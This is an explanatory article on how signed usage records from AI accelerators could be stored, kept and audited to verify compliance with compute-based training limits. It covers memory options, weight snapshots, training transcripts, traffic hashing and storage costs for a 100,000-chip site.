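# Storing, keeping and auditing AI chip usage records

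## What AI chip usage records are and what an auditor wants from them

An AI chip usage record is a signed entry describing what one chip did over some period. It may contain the number of operations the chip performed, how long it was active, or a short fingerprint of what its memory held. With enough of these records, an outside auditor could later check whether the organisation running the chips had used them to train a very large AI model. No government appears to require such records today, but there is a small technical literature, some related export law, and the maintenance data that data centres already collect.

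Whoever runs the chips and has to show compliance is the operator. The auditor is whoever does the checking, which could be a regulator, a hired firm or a treaty body. (The technical papers mostly call them the Prover and the Verifier.)

### Accelerators and large training runs

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a data-centre processor that does very large numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Training a neural network consists mostly of these operations. Engineers count the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) puts NVIDIA's H100, a common reference chip, at about 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers.

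Even at that speed, a single chip would take years to train a modern model. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP to train, equivalent to ten years on one H100 at full speed. Google's PaLM, two years later, would have taken the same chip about 81 years. Developers therefore split the work across many chips. The weights of a large model (the numbers that training adjusts) also don't fit into one chip's memory, so each chip holds part of them, and the chips exchange results over fast links with each small adjustment. Shavit describes large runs as using hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reserve the term "large-scale" for the use of thousands of AI chips over multiple months.

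An audit is conceivable only because large-scale training needs so much hardware. Thousands of linked accelerators need a building and a great deal of electricity, and the chips come from a handful of manufacturers. But an auditor who finds the building still knows little about what the chips were used for. Shavit points out that training a model for a harmful purpose takes the same hardware as training one for a useful purpose, and that the difference lies at most in the code and the data. The auditor therefore needs some trace of the computation to learn what was done.

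### Why a rule might count FLOP

A rule has to be based on something measurable, and the most common proposal is the total FLOP used to train a model. Models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable. An auditor can also estimate the total during a run, before there is a finished model to test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the size of a run as "sometimes" a proxy for risk, and cites the EU AI Act and the US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 (which President Trump revoked in 2025) as policies that focus on run size.

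Training compute is a loose proxy, as its proponents mostly concede. Shavit notes that extrapolating from training compute does not reliably predict what a particular model will be able to do. Better algorithms get the same capability out of fewer FLOP, so a fixed threshold gradually permits more than its drafters intended. Small models can also do harm, and once someone has trained a forbidden model, copies of it can run on consumer hardware, far from any audit. Usage records don't help justify the choice of threshold either. Baker and colleagues point out that even if an auditor proved that a model took fewer than X operations to train, someone would still have to argue separately that X was the right number.

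### What goes into a record

The simplest record is a time-stamped count of the operations a chip has performed. An auditor can learn from it how busy the chip was over a given period, but not what it was running. A day of full activity could be part of a forbidden training run, a climate simulation, or answering chatbot users. Shavit sees no straightforward way to determine whether a chip is running a training job or some other heavy workload. Scher and Thiergart think that classifying workloads by external signs such as power consumption is likely to be difficult when the operator is a state that wants to disguise them.

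There are two ways around this. The first is what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of everything its chips did, lets the auditor verify the entries, and then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. The second is to record something specific to the model itself. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) fingerprints the weights in memory at random moments. The two methods work well together, since a fingerprint is one way to test whether a register entry is true. Fingerprints also make possible rules about more than the amount of computation. If the operator has to produce the training run that matches a fingerprint, the auditor can ask what data went into it, or how much of it was reinforcement learning.

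These records are only as useful as the auditor's reasons for believing them, which come from standard tools of cryptography and chip security.

A *hash* is a short string that a public formula computes from data of any length. Changing one digit of the data produces a completely different hash. Nobody can work out the data from its hash or, in practice, find other data with the same hash. A chip can therefore reduce many gigabytes of memory to a few dozen bytes that reveal nothing about the model.

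A *signature* ties a record to the chip that signed it. The chip uses a secret number, its private key, to compute a tag for each record. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this chip produced the tag and that nobody has altered the record since. This works only while the private key stays secret, because anyone who extracts it can sign any record as if they were the chip.

A *commitment* is a hash that one party gives another so that any later change to the hashed data can be detected. Suppose an operator gives the auditor the hash of its training data in March. If the operator has to show the data in June, the auditor hashes what it receives and compares the two hashes. Until then, the auditor learns nothing about the data unless it can guess the data and test the guess against the hash. To prevent this, people usually mix a random number into the data before hashing.

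A genuine chip with altered firmware could still sign false records, so signatures alone are not enough. *Attestation* checks the firmware. The chip measures its own firmware and settings, signs the measurements and sends them to a service that compares them with known good values. NVIDIA already runs this check, daily or on demand, for customers of its fleet-monitoring service, but only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the older Hopper chips, which include the H100. For usage records, the known good firmware would have to be firmware that does the logging.

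### An operator who cheats only in secret

How much proof an auditor needs depends on how it expects the operator to behave. Shavit borrows the idea of a *covert adversary* from cryptography, meaning an operator that may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant.

This makes the auditor's job much easier. The auditor only has to make detection likely enough to deter the operator from cheating, and checking a sample of chips may be enough for that. The auditor can also learn from an operator's refusal to cooperate, which Shavit compares to a company stonewalling its financial auditors. Baker and colleagues cite nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent for presuming a violation in such cases, and add that an agreement could make refusal itself a breach.

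The assumption suits companies, which face fines and prosecution under domestic law, but it is weaker for states. No usage record will stop a government that openly leaves an agreement, since it is no longer acting covertly, and one that stays in and cheats can spend far more on the attempt than a company could. As Shavit acknowledges, anyone with unlimited physical access to a chip can eventually defeat its signing and attestation. The operator always has that access. Shavit answers that most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector can find afterwards. That seems plausible, but it means somebody has to inspect some of the hardware as well as the records.

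A covert cheat will also prefer losing records to forging them, because a forged record is hard to make and hard to explain away, while a lost one looks like the result of a broken chip. Chips break all the time in a large data centre. Much of the difficulty in storing and auditing these records comes from this similarity between deliberate losses and ordinary failures.

### Where a chip is and what it did

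Usage logging and location verification serve different purposes, though public debate tends to conflate them and current law is almost entirely about location. Location verification is meant to establish that a chip is still in the country or building where its owner declared it. Inspectors can count chips on site, or servers at known places can exchange signals with a chip and estimate its distance from the response time. A chip that passes every such test may still be used to train a forbidden model. Usage records, however complete for a registered site, cannot reveal a warehouse of accelerators that nobody registered. Scher and Thiergart treat the two as separate goals and put location first, because an auditor can only account for the chips it knows about.

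As of early December 2026, accelerators produce plenty of maintenance data. NVIDIA says its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, can track power, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth and hardware errors, among other things. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported on 30 November that the company will make non-US "neoclouds" (firms that rent out AI chips) use the service to verify where chips are. The telemetry is useful for spotting a failing chip, but it comes from a program on the operator's own server, so it is weak evidence against whoever controls that server. A utilisation figure also has the same defect as any other activity counter.

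The leading proposal in Congress is the Chip Security Act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that party and committee leaders have now cleared it for the annual defence bill, but it has not passed. The act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring of exported chips, but not a log of what they compute.

One new rule comes closer to regulating how chips are used. In November, BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, issued a rule on remote access, in which customers rent computing power in a third country instead of importing chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of peak speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access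 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. The rule also covers remote access for training models that go to such companies (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). Although the rule therefore depends partly on what the chips are used for, the evidence that BIS expects is about who the customers are. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters should obtain and keep records of a data centre's checks on who owns or controls its clients.

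Logging chip usage for audit is still a proposal. Baker and colleagues place chips that log traces of their activity in one of six possible layers of verification, alongside measures such as network taps, power sensors and whistleblower programmes. They expect that, without substantial further research, operators could get around the layers that depend on chips and sensors.

### A site of 100,000 accelerators

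A numerical example makes the trade-offs easier to judge. Suppose an operator runs 100,000 accelerators at one site, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, about as fast as an H100. A rule applies to any training run above 10^26 FLOP, and inspectors visit every 90 days.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so one chip at full speed performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. Dividing 10^26 by that gives about 1.16 million chip-days. The whole site working together would cross the threshold in 11.6 days. (It could repeat the training of GPT-3 in under an hour.)

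| Quantity | Value at full speed |
|---|---|
| Work of one accelerator in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP |
| Threshold of the rule | 10^26 FLOP, or about 1.16 million chip-days |
| Time for the whole site to reach the threshold | 11.6 days |
| Capacity of the site between two inspections | 9 million chip-days, or about 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Chips needed to reach the threshold in 90 days | about 12,900 |
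| Chips needed to reach it in a year | about 3,200 |

An inspector who arrives every 90 days could thus miss several forbidden runs that start and finish between visits, which is the basic reason for keeping records. The lower rows matter just as much, because an operator in no hurry would set aside only 13 per cent of the chips for one interval, or about 3 per cent for a year, and use the rest for legitimate work. To rule out such a run, compute accounting has to keep unexplained activity below 1.16 million of the 9 million chip-days in an interval, which is the same 13 per cent, and lower still if a run can straddle two inspections.

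Real training never reaches full speed. At 40 per cent of full speed, the threshold run would take 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on the whole site. An auditor should probably still assume full speed, as Shavit does, because cheating would use the fewest chip-days at that speed.

Newer hardware, by contrast, reaches the threshold in fewer chip-days. Chips three times as fast would need about 386,000 chip-days, or under four days of running the site. Lower-precision arithmetic also shortens the time. Recent accelerators handle 8-bit numbers roughly twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a developer who can train at 8 bits reaches 10^26 operations in about half the time, assuming that the rule counts both kinds of operation alike. An operation count would be hard to interpret without the precision.

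The designer of a record system for this site must decide whether to store the records on the chip or on the server beside it, and where to store the much bulkier data the hashes are computed from. They must also choose how long to keep both, and whether to send them over a network or hold them until an inspector visits. Other decisions include who holds and reads them, how many of the 100,000 chips to check, and what to conclude when a record that should exist is missing.

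## Choosing where on the chip or server the records are written

Usage records are small, but it is hard to store them where the operator can't erase them unnoticed. A server full of accelerators has terabytes of disk, all under the operator's control, while the memory best protected from the operator may hold only a few hundred bits. Most proposals therefore keep a small, hard-to-alter part of the evidence on the chip and store the rest where there is more space.

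### How much memory a log needs

A record of 128 bytes has room for everything an auditor is likely to want. A hash takes 32 bytes and a signature 64, which leaves 8 bytes each for the chip's identity, a serial number, the time and a count of operations. Suppose the chip writes one such record every hour into a memory of fixed size. When the memory is full, each new record replaces the oldest one. The time a record survives is then:

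overwrite time = memory size / (record size × records per day)

Hourly records of 128 bytes each take up 3,072 bytes a day, so a memory of 64 KB (65,536 bytes) holds about 21 days of them. An inspector who visits the example site every 90 days would find only the last three weeks of records. A forbidden run on the whole site takes only 11.6 days, so it could finish and its records could be overwritten long before the visit. Each chip needs about 276,480 bytes to hold 90 days of records.

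| One record every | Overwrite time of 64 KB | Memory needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| minute | 8.5 hours | 16.6 MB |
| hour | 21 days | 276 KB |
| 4 hours | 85 days | 69 KB |
| day | 512 days | 11.5 KB |

Some accelerators already keep logs that overwrite their oldest entries. The manual for nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line management tool, describes an "accounting mode" that collects statistics on each program that runs on the accelerator. Once the list is full, new entries replace the oldest. An administrator can switch this mode off or clear the list with a single command, so the log is no use for auditing an operator who wants to hide how the accelerator was used.

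Daily summaries would fit almost anywhere and preserve total usage, but they lose its timing within the day. Suppose the example site serves customers at half speed for 18 hours a day and trains a forbidden model at full speed for the other six. The training run would reach the threshold in 46 nights. Each chip's daily summary would show 62.5 per cent activity, the same as if it had served customers at a steady rate all day. Hourly records would show 100,000 chips jumping to full activity at the same hour every night, which would be hard to explain as customer demand.

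A daily summary also has room for only one hash. The firmware can hash the 24 hourly hashes together, but the auditor can then check any one of them only if the operator has kept all 24. With daily summaries, each lost record removes a day of evidence instead of an hour.

Some of this loss is avoidable. If the firmware signs the whole log when the auditor reads it, individual records don't need signatures, which frees 64 bytes in each daily record. Twenty-four of those bytes could store each hour's activity level to within half a per cent, which would make the nightly jumps visible again. Alternatively, the chip could keep hourly records for the latest 14 days and daily summaries for the 76 days before, which would take about 53 KB. An operator that knows the inspection dates could still time its cheating to fall in the period covered only by daily summaries.

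### The candidate memories

*On-die SRAM* is the fast working memory inside the processor itself. An H100 has 50 MB of it as shared cache. The computation needs nearly all of that, but reserving a few hundred kilobytes for records would make little difference. Physically tampering with it requires opening the chip package. But SRAM loses its contents when the power is cut, which would let the operator erase the log by unplugging the machine, so on its own it can serve only as a buffer.

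*Fuses* are microscopic links that a chip can burn once to change a bit permanently. They offer the best protection against erasure because nobody can practically restore a burnt fuse, but chips have very few to spare. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) proposes a system in which chips stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their licences, and he considers recording used licences in spare fuses. He guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits, which is too few for even one 128-byte record (1,024 bits).

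Fuses can therefore hold a counter but not a log. With 100 spare bits, a counter that must last five years can advance about once every 18 days. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) estimates that a future chip with 2,000 antifuses (which form a connection when written, instead of breaking one) could advance its counter once a day for five years. Writing antifuses takes a high voltage from outside the circuit, and Petrie acknowledges that an attacker may be able to disable the source. The chip would have to refuse to work whenever a write fails.

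*High-bandwidth memory* sits in stacks beside the processor, inside the same package, and holds the model during training. A standard H100 has 80 GB, and the 276 KB of hourly records would take up less than 0.001% of it. But this memory loses its contents without power, and any program the operator runs can write to it unless the firmware reserves a region for the log.

*Flash on the accelerator board* keeps its contents without power, and a log would not wear it out. A block of this kind of flash typically lasts for around 100,000 erasures. In a 64 KB log with hourly records, the chip would erase each block once every 21 days, or about 86 times in five years. Wear would be a problem only if the chip constantly rewrote a value in one place. At one write a minute, that block would reach its limit in about ten weeks.

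An operator with physical access can usually rewrite flash from outside. Signatures prevent the operator from inventing records, but Petrie points out that they don't prevent *replay*, in which an attacker restores an earlier state of the memory. The operator copies the flash, does the forbidden training, and then writes the old copy back. All the signatures in the old copy are valid, and the log looks as if the chip had been switched off in the meantime. A counter in fuses can reveal the replay, because it will have advanced past the value in the restored log. But if the counter advances only once every 18 days, the whole site could complete an 11.6-day run and restore the old log between advances.

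The server's *management controller* is a small separate computer on the main board that lets administrators monitor and restart the server even when its main processor is off. It usually has at least tens of megabytes of flash memory. It can collect data from the accelerator without going through the server's operating system. NVIDIA's *User Visible Statistics* lists the memory-repair counts that administrators can read this way. The controller could collect usage records the same way. But the same administrators can wipe or replace the controller's software, so records stored there are about as safe as records on a disk.

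The *host disk* has terabytes of space and could hold hourly records for the life of the hardware, but the operator can delete or replace anything on it. A *hash chain* lets an auditor detect such changes. The firmware includes the hash of the previous record in each new one and keeps the latest hash on the chip. If the operator alters or removes a record on the disk, the hash recomputed from the disk records no longer matches the one on the chip. Only this 32-byte hash needs protection, and updating it hourly means about 44,000 writes in five years, which flash memory can withstand. The auditor can tell that records have been altered or removed but cannot recover the originals.

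The capacities and wear limits in the table are typical of each kind of hardware, except those of the spare fuses, for which the only source is Petrie's guess.

| Place | Capacity | Survives power loss | Write endurance | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-die SRAM | Tens of MB, nearly all in use | No | No practical limit | Firmware, and the operator's programs where firmware lets them |
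| Fuses | Tens to hundreds of spare bits | Yes | One write per bit | Firmware can add bits, nobody can undo them |
| High-bandwidth memory | 80 GB on a standard H100 | No | No practical limit | The operator's programs, outside any reserved region |
| Flash on the board | Varies; NVIDIA's manual gives no figure | Yes | About 100,000 erasures per block | Firmware, and anyone who can reach the board |
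| Management controller | Tens of MB to several GB | Yes | Thousands of erasures or more | The operator's administrators |
| Host disk | Terabytes | Yes | Hundreds to thousands of full rewrites | The operator |

### Whether accelerators have rewritable permanent memory

NVIDIA's documentation shows that its AI accelerators have rewritable permanent memory, at least on the board. Some people in informal discussions of on-chip governance have guessed that accelerators have none, which would mean that no log could survive a power cut on today's hardware without help from the server.

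NVIDIA's products have had non-volatile memory on the board, called the InfoROM, since the Fermi generation of 2010, according to the company's *cuda.core.system.InforomInfo* documentation. The nvidia-smi manual describes the InfoROM as "a small, persistent store". It holds the board's configuration, power-management data, records of memory errors, and a "black box" that the software updates from time to time.

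The black box already contains a crude usage record. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026) defines one of the box's fields as the total number of seconds the GPU has had its driver loaded. An auditor could compare this number at two inspections 90 days apart. An increase of 7.8 million seconds would mean that the driver had been loaded the whole time, but it would not show how hard the chip had worked.

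The InfoROM also stores records of memory repairs. When part of an accelerator's memory fails, the hardware can substitute a spare row, and the record of that substitution lasts for the life of the GPU. NVIDIA allows up to 512 of these repairs on the A100 and H100, and a later repair of a serious error can displace an earlier one made for a minor error. So the InfoROM can be rewritten, even though it stores data permanently. If each record takes eight bytes, which is my assumption and would be generous for a simple address, 512 records would take 4 KB. NVIDIA doesn't give the InfoROM's total size in the manual, and how much of it is free is unknown.

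It is less clear how well the InfoROM would resist deliberate changes by an operator. On Ampere and later chips, nvidia-smi no longer lets administrators clear the lifetime error counts, so NVIDIA can evidently block resets through its own tool. NVIDIA's software also verifies checksums when it reads the InfoROM. A checksum detects accidental damage, but unlike a signature it needs no secret key, so someone who rewrote the flash directly could compute a new one.

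The H100's security features are better evidence of protected memory. NVIDIA states in its product brief for one version of the chip that the board authenticates its firmware before starting and blocks *rollback*, the installation of an older version. To block rollback, the hardware has to store the lowest version it may accept where the operator can't reset it. Petrie infers that the H100 has secure non-volatile memory, but he could not establish how much of it is free. The earlier guess may still be right about the processor die itself, since chipmakers rarely build flash into processors made with the most advanced manufacturing techniques.

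### Shavit's design for logging on the chip

Shavit avoids most of the space problem by letting the operator store the model data and protecting only the hashes. Shavit's procedure for each chip runs as follows:

1. At every clock cycle, there is a very small probability that the firmware interrupts the chip and briefly freezes it.
2. The chip sends a copy of its part of the model's weights to the server's main processor, which saves the copy in the operator's own long-term storage.
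3. The firmware computes a hash of the same weights.
4. The firmware writes the hash to non-volatile memory on the chip that nothing else can write to. (In a variant, the chip signs the hash and sends it to a server that the auditor trusts.)
5. The chip resumes its work.
6. At an inspection, the auditor reads the hash and asks the operator for the weights that match it.

The hash commits to specific weights, so the operator can't answer the last request with different ones. If the operator has lost or deleted its copy, the hash is still evidence that those weights existed.

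These hashes need little room. Shavit assumes an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days, or nine per inspection interval. Because the times are random, some chips will take more. About 44 of the 100,000 chips would need room for more than 20 records, but room for 30, just under 4 KB, would be enough for practically all of them. The copies of the weights take many gigabytes each, so they go to the operator's storage.

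At an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days, a forbidden run that takes 1.16 million chip-days would leave about 116,000 snapshots, however many chips the operator spreads it over. Any one chip that spends 11.6 days on the run would still have a 31 per cent chance of recording nothing.

The snapshot times have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap the real weights for a harmless model just before each snapshot and swap them back afterwards. Shavit considers letting a trusted central server order the snapshots, so that there could be fewer of them. The operator might then delay the server's signal until it had made the swap, and Shavit leaves that problem open.

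Freezing a chip to take a snapshot wastes computing time. Chips that train a model together wait for one another at every step, so one frozen chip can hold up all the rest. Shavit warns that the losses could become large, and on the example site they would. One snapshot per chip every ten days means 10,000 a day across the site, or one every 8.6 seconds. Copying 80 GB from an H100 to its host takes slightly more than a second at best. If each freeze lasts one second and every chip has to wait, a training run on the whole site loses about 12 per cent of its time. In a run on 12,900 chips, a chip freezes only every 67 seconds, and the run loses 1.5 per cent. The chip could shorten the freeze by copying the weights to a spare part of its own memory and sending them to the host in the background, but large training runs tend to leave little memory spare.

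The firmware also has to locate the weights, which different training programs store in different regions of memory. Shavit suggests that the chip log the regions that supposedly hold the weights, together with the compiled program, so that the auditor can later check whether they do. A more intrusive option is to run only programs that a trusted server has approved in advance. Neither option helps with jobs such as climate modelling, which have no weights to record. Until someone finds a reliable way to tell such jobs from training, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the operator lets the auditor monitor.

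All of this depends on the operator running the logging firmware. Shavit proposes that chipmakers sign only firmware that logs, and that chips refuse anything unsigned. He cites NVIDIA's limits on cryptocurrency mining, which the company enforced through firmware in a similar way. The chips also need rollback protection to block older signed versions that don't log. An operator might still run the old firmware for months and update just before the inspection, so each chip would have to attest early on that it had been updated. A state that suspects the chipmaker of colluding with the operator also has to worry about backdoors in the signed firmware.

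### Keeping the chips powered between inspections

Chips that never lose power can keep the log in ordinary memory instead of permanent storage, which Baker and colleagues describe as a variant of secure storage. In their scheme, chips issue *certificates*, signed records of what a workload did, and the auditor has to be sure that the operator hasn't hidden any. Instead of staying on continuously, a chip could keep the certificates in protected permanent storage. It could also store just a count of them there, which takes a few bytes, so the auditor knows how many the operator must produce.

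When the auditor asks for the records, it sends a fresh random number, which the chip includes in its signed reply so that the operator can't pass off an old reply as new. The auditor also needs proof that the chip never restarted, and Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to get it.

One way to detect a restart is to have the system software keep a secure count of the time since the chip started. If the last inspection was 90 days ago and the count shows 31 days, the chip must have restarted since the inspection, and any certificates from before the restart are gone. Another way is for the auditor to give the chip a password when it starts, and for the chip to keep it only in memory. If the chip loses power, it loses the password and can't return it at the inspection. The auditor and the chip encrypt the password whenever they send it, because otherwise the operator could copy it and give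 it back to the chip after a restart. Electricity meters could provide a separate check that the chips stayed on.

This would work on chips with no free permanent memory, but it fits poorly with ordinary maintenance. NVIDIA lists faults after which administrators have to reset an accelerator or reboot its server, and recommends cutting the power if the reset doesn't fix the problem. The memory repairs described above also take effect only after a reset. Resets clear the accelerator's state, probably including any certificates in its memory.

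These interruptions could erase many records at a large site. Suppose one chip in a thousand restarts each day, though the actual rate depends on the hardware and how the operator runs it. After 90 days, about 8,600 of the 100,000 chips would have restarted at least once. The auditor would have lost the records of some 390,000 chip-days, a third of what a forbidden run requires. The operator could hand over the certificates before a planned restart, but not before a sudden failure. The powered variant therefore seems best suited to short inspection intervals, or to use alongside a permanent count of certificates.

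### Retrofitting older chips and designing new ones

A firmware update can add logging to chips already in use if they have spare protected memory. Petrie's licensing scheme needs the same kind of memory. He estimates that a proof of concept for the scheme would take three months and a more robust version six months. He thinks chips already sold could receive the scheme within a year, while purpose-built hardware would take two to four years. These are rough guesses, made without access to the chips' internal designs.

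Petrie also describes a fallback for chips with no free secure memory. Each time such a chip starts, it generates a request containing random data and cannot compute until the regulator signs the request. Applied to usage records, this would give the auditor a list of every restart. The list would not recover records lost in a power failure, but the operator could not hide the failure.

The records are better protected if the operator can't get at the board. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure around the accelerator, all of its memory and an added "guarantee processor". Any attempt to open the enclosure wipes the key that signs the records, and can also blow enough fuses to disable the accelerator permanently. Ordinary flash would then be adequate for the log, since the operator couldn't rewrite it without triggering this response. However,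 the enclosure has to let out a great deal of heat, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies cooling as a particular challenge for such designs.

An added processor may not be able to take its own weight snapshots. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists direct access to the accelerator's memory as one possible source of data, and snapshots for auditing as one use of it. But this access depends on how the two processors are connected. Baker and colleagues think it would be very difficult to tap the link between an AI chip and its high-bandwidth memory, because the two share a package and exchange terabytes per second. On existing hardware, the added processor would probably have to rely on the accelerator's firmware to supply the weights. It could measure power consumption without that firmware, and one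 prototype already does so at high resolution.

Adding thousands of antifuses to the die probably requires a new chip design, as does independent access to the weights. Until that design is available, manufacturers will keep selling chips without either feature, and the number of chips that can only be retrofitted will keep growing.

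## Storing the full data behind the hashes

The few kilobytes of hashes on each chip are of little use unless the operator also keeps the data behind them, which takes a far larger archive. If the operator has deleted the weights behind a logged hash, the auditor can't recover them from the hash and knows only that they existed. The operator can store the archive on its own disks, but the files have to stay complete and readable until the auditor asks for them.

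The archive may contain copies of chip memory, a history of each training run, or the network traffic in and out of the site, depending on what the hashes cover.

### Weight snapshots

The example site's 10,000 daily snapshots, at 80 GB each, take up 800 TB a day, or 292 PB a year (a petabyte, PB, is 1,000 TB). Hourly usage records from the same chips, at 128 bytes each, take up about 112 GB a year, which would fit on a laptop. The snapshots need 2.6 million times as much storage as the records.

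The disks for the snapshots are still cheap by the standards of such a site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) puts the price of a 28 TB hard disk at about €500. A year of snapshots would fill some 10,400 of these disks and cost €5.2 million, or €52 per accelerator. Each eight-accelerator server would fill less than one disk a year. These figures cover a single copy on bare disks and exclude electricity and the machines to run the disks.

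The 80 GB is the chip's whole memory, and weights take up only part of it during training. Firmware that could reliably identify the weights would store much less data. But newer accelerators have two or three times as much memory.

### Training transcripts

An auditor can learn very little from a snapshot alone, because it contains only one chip's share of a model. Shavit points out that the auditor doesn't know the other shares or even how many there are. But the starting weights, the settings and the order of the training data almost completely determine that share, so an operator who has kept all of these can show which training run the snapshot came from.

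Shavit calls this collection a *training transcript*. It has three parts: the settings (including the code and the random seed), the training data in the order the model saw them, and *checkpoints*, which are copies of the whole model saved at intervals during the run. Re-running the entire training would cost as much as the original, so the auditor checks only parts of it:

1. The operator gives the auditor hashes of the transcript.
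2. The auditor chooses some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints.
3. The operator loads the earlier checkpoint of each pair, and the data that followed it, into a computing cluster that both sides trust.
4. The cluster confirms that these files match the hashes, then repeats the training between the two checkpoints.
5. It compares the result with the later checkpoint or, for the stretch that produced a snapshot, with the snapshot.

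Scher and Thiergart call the mutually trusted infrastructure for this "a tall order".

A checkpoint has to contain more than the weights. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) built a system for auditing fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Their checkpoints also include the training algorithm's running averages for every weight, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. If any of these is missing, a re-run can diverge from the original run even though the saved weights look right.

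If someone used the whole example site to train a forbidden model with a trillion weights, and each weight took 12 bytes with its running averages, one checkpoint would be 12 TB. Hourly checkpoints over the 11.6 days would take up 3.3 PB, about a third of the 9.3 PB of snapshots from the same run. The text would add less than 100 TB. These volumes are modest, but the operator also has to keep transcripts of small runs. As Shavit notes, without a matching transcript the auditor can't tell whether a snapshot came from a small permitted run or a large forbidden one.

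A complete transcript may also be false. An operator could report one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting from where the last had finished. Shavit would therefore require every run to start from random weights that a short seed can reproduce. The chip could also log a hash of the settings and data before training starts, when the operator can't yet know what weights a snapshot will capture. Logging the data in advance is difficult when the model generates its own training data during the run, as in reinforcement learning. The security of the re-running test is a bigger problem for transcripts than disk space, because researchers have already fooled earlier versions and Shavit leaves a provably secure one to future work.

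### Network traffic

Cankaya and colleagues propose hashing traffic instead of chip memory. Devices on every cable between the data centre and the outside world would hash whatever passes through, so the results of an undeclared job could not leave without being recorded. The operator would have to store everything the devices hash.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the volume of data for 100,000 accelerators of the H100's generation, each producing 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for chatbot users. The site sends out 200 million tokens a second. Because chatbots stream their answers, each token travels in its own message of about 200 bytes. Each message fills one network frame, the unit in which network equipment sends data, and the device computes a 32-byte hash of every frame. In a year, the auditor accumulates about 200 PB of hashes and the operator about 1,260 PB of plaintext.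 Disks for the plaintext would cost roughly €22.5 million, which they put at less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

| Data from 100,000 accelerators | Volume per year | Cost of disks |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly usage records | 112 GB | Part of one disk |
| Weight snapshots of 80 GB | 292 PB | €5.2 million |
| Hashes of traffic, one per token | 200 PB | €3.6 million |
| Plaintext of traffic | 1,260 PB | €22.5 million |

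Cankaya and colleagues call their figures a pessimistic upper bound and expect better data management to reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude. Many services send several tokens in a message, and a frame can hold up to 1,500 bytes. Most of each message is a fixed template that the operator could regenerate instead of storing. The estimate also leaves out compression and assumes that every accelerator is busy all year. Storing only the tokens, at three bytes each, would by itself reduce the plaintext to about 19 PB.

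The estimate may be too low for sites that train models. It ignores incoming data, which is reasonable for a site that answers text prompts but perhaps not for one that imports video to train on. It also covers only data that crosses the site's boundary, so an operator that trains models would need to keep transcripts as well.

### How much data to put under one hash

The auditor can avoid storing nearly all of the 200 PB of hashes by having each hash cover more frames. At 150 frames per hash, an example from Cankaya and colleagues, the hashes take up 1.3 PB. The operator then needs an index of what each hash covers. If one answer fills 120 frames and the next fills 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 frames of the second. To reproduce that hash, the operator has to find both prompts and both answers and put the frames back in their original order.

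Larger units require the auditor to recompute more for each check. Cankaya and colleagues consider the extreme case of a single hash for a month of traffic. This takes almost no storage, but the auditor must recompute the whole month, and a single lost frame would make that month impossible to check. If the units are very small, the auditor may be able to guess the data from the hashes.

A *Merkle tree* avoids part of this trade-off. The device hashes small pieces of the data, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. The auditor receives that final hash. To show that one piece out of a million belongs under it, the operator supplies the piece and 20 other hashes, which take up 640 bytes. The auditor stores very little and can still check a small piece, if the operator has kept the lower hashes or can recompute them.

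With or without a tree, a re-run has to start from a saved state, so for training the trade-off is how often to save one. For a 200-step fine-tuning run, Xia and colleagues calculate that saving a checkpoint every 10 steps takes 0.77 GiB, and the auditor must repeat 5.5 steps on average to check one. Saving every 100 steps takes a seventh of the space but raises that average to 50.5 steps. For the trillion-weight run above, repeating the hour between two checkpoints would occupy a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips for about 100 hours. Checkpoints every ten minutes would cut that to 17 hours but raise the storage from 3.3 PB to 20 PB. Since 20 PB of disk costs under €400,000, frequent checkpoints seem the better choice, as long as saving them doesn't delay training.

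Recording in finer detail soon becomes impractical. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, divide a fine-tuning run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps, and save the data at the edges of each block. The auditor can then re-run one block inside a protected area of an ordinary processor, which is too small for the whole model. They tested this on a model with 14 billion weights and 2,048 training examples:

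| Size of a block | Storage | Time to check one block | Slowdown of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 4 steps | 304 GB | 30 seconds | 28% |
| 4 layers, 8 steps | 206 GB | 78 seconds | 17% |
| 4 layers, 16 steps | 179 GB | 122 seconds | 11% |

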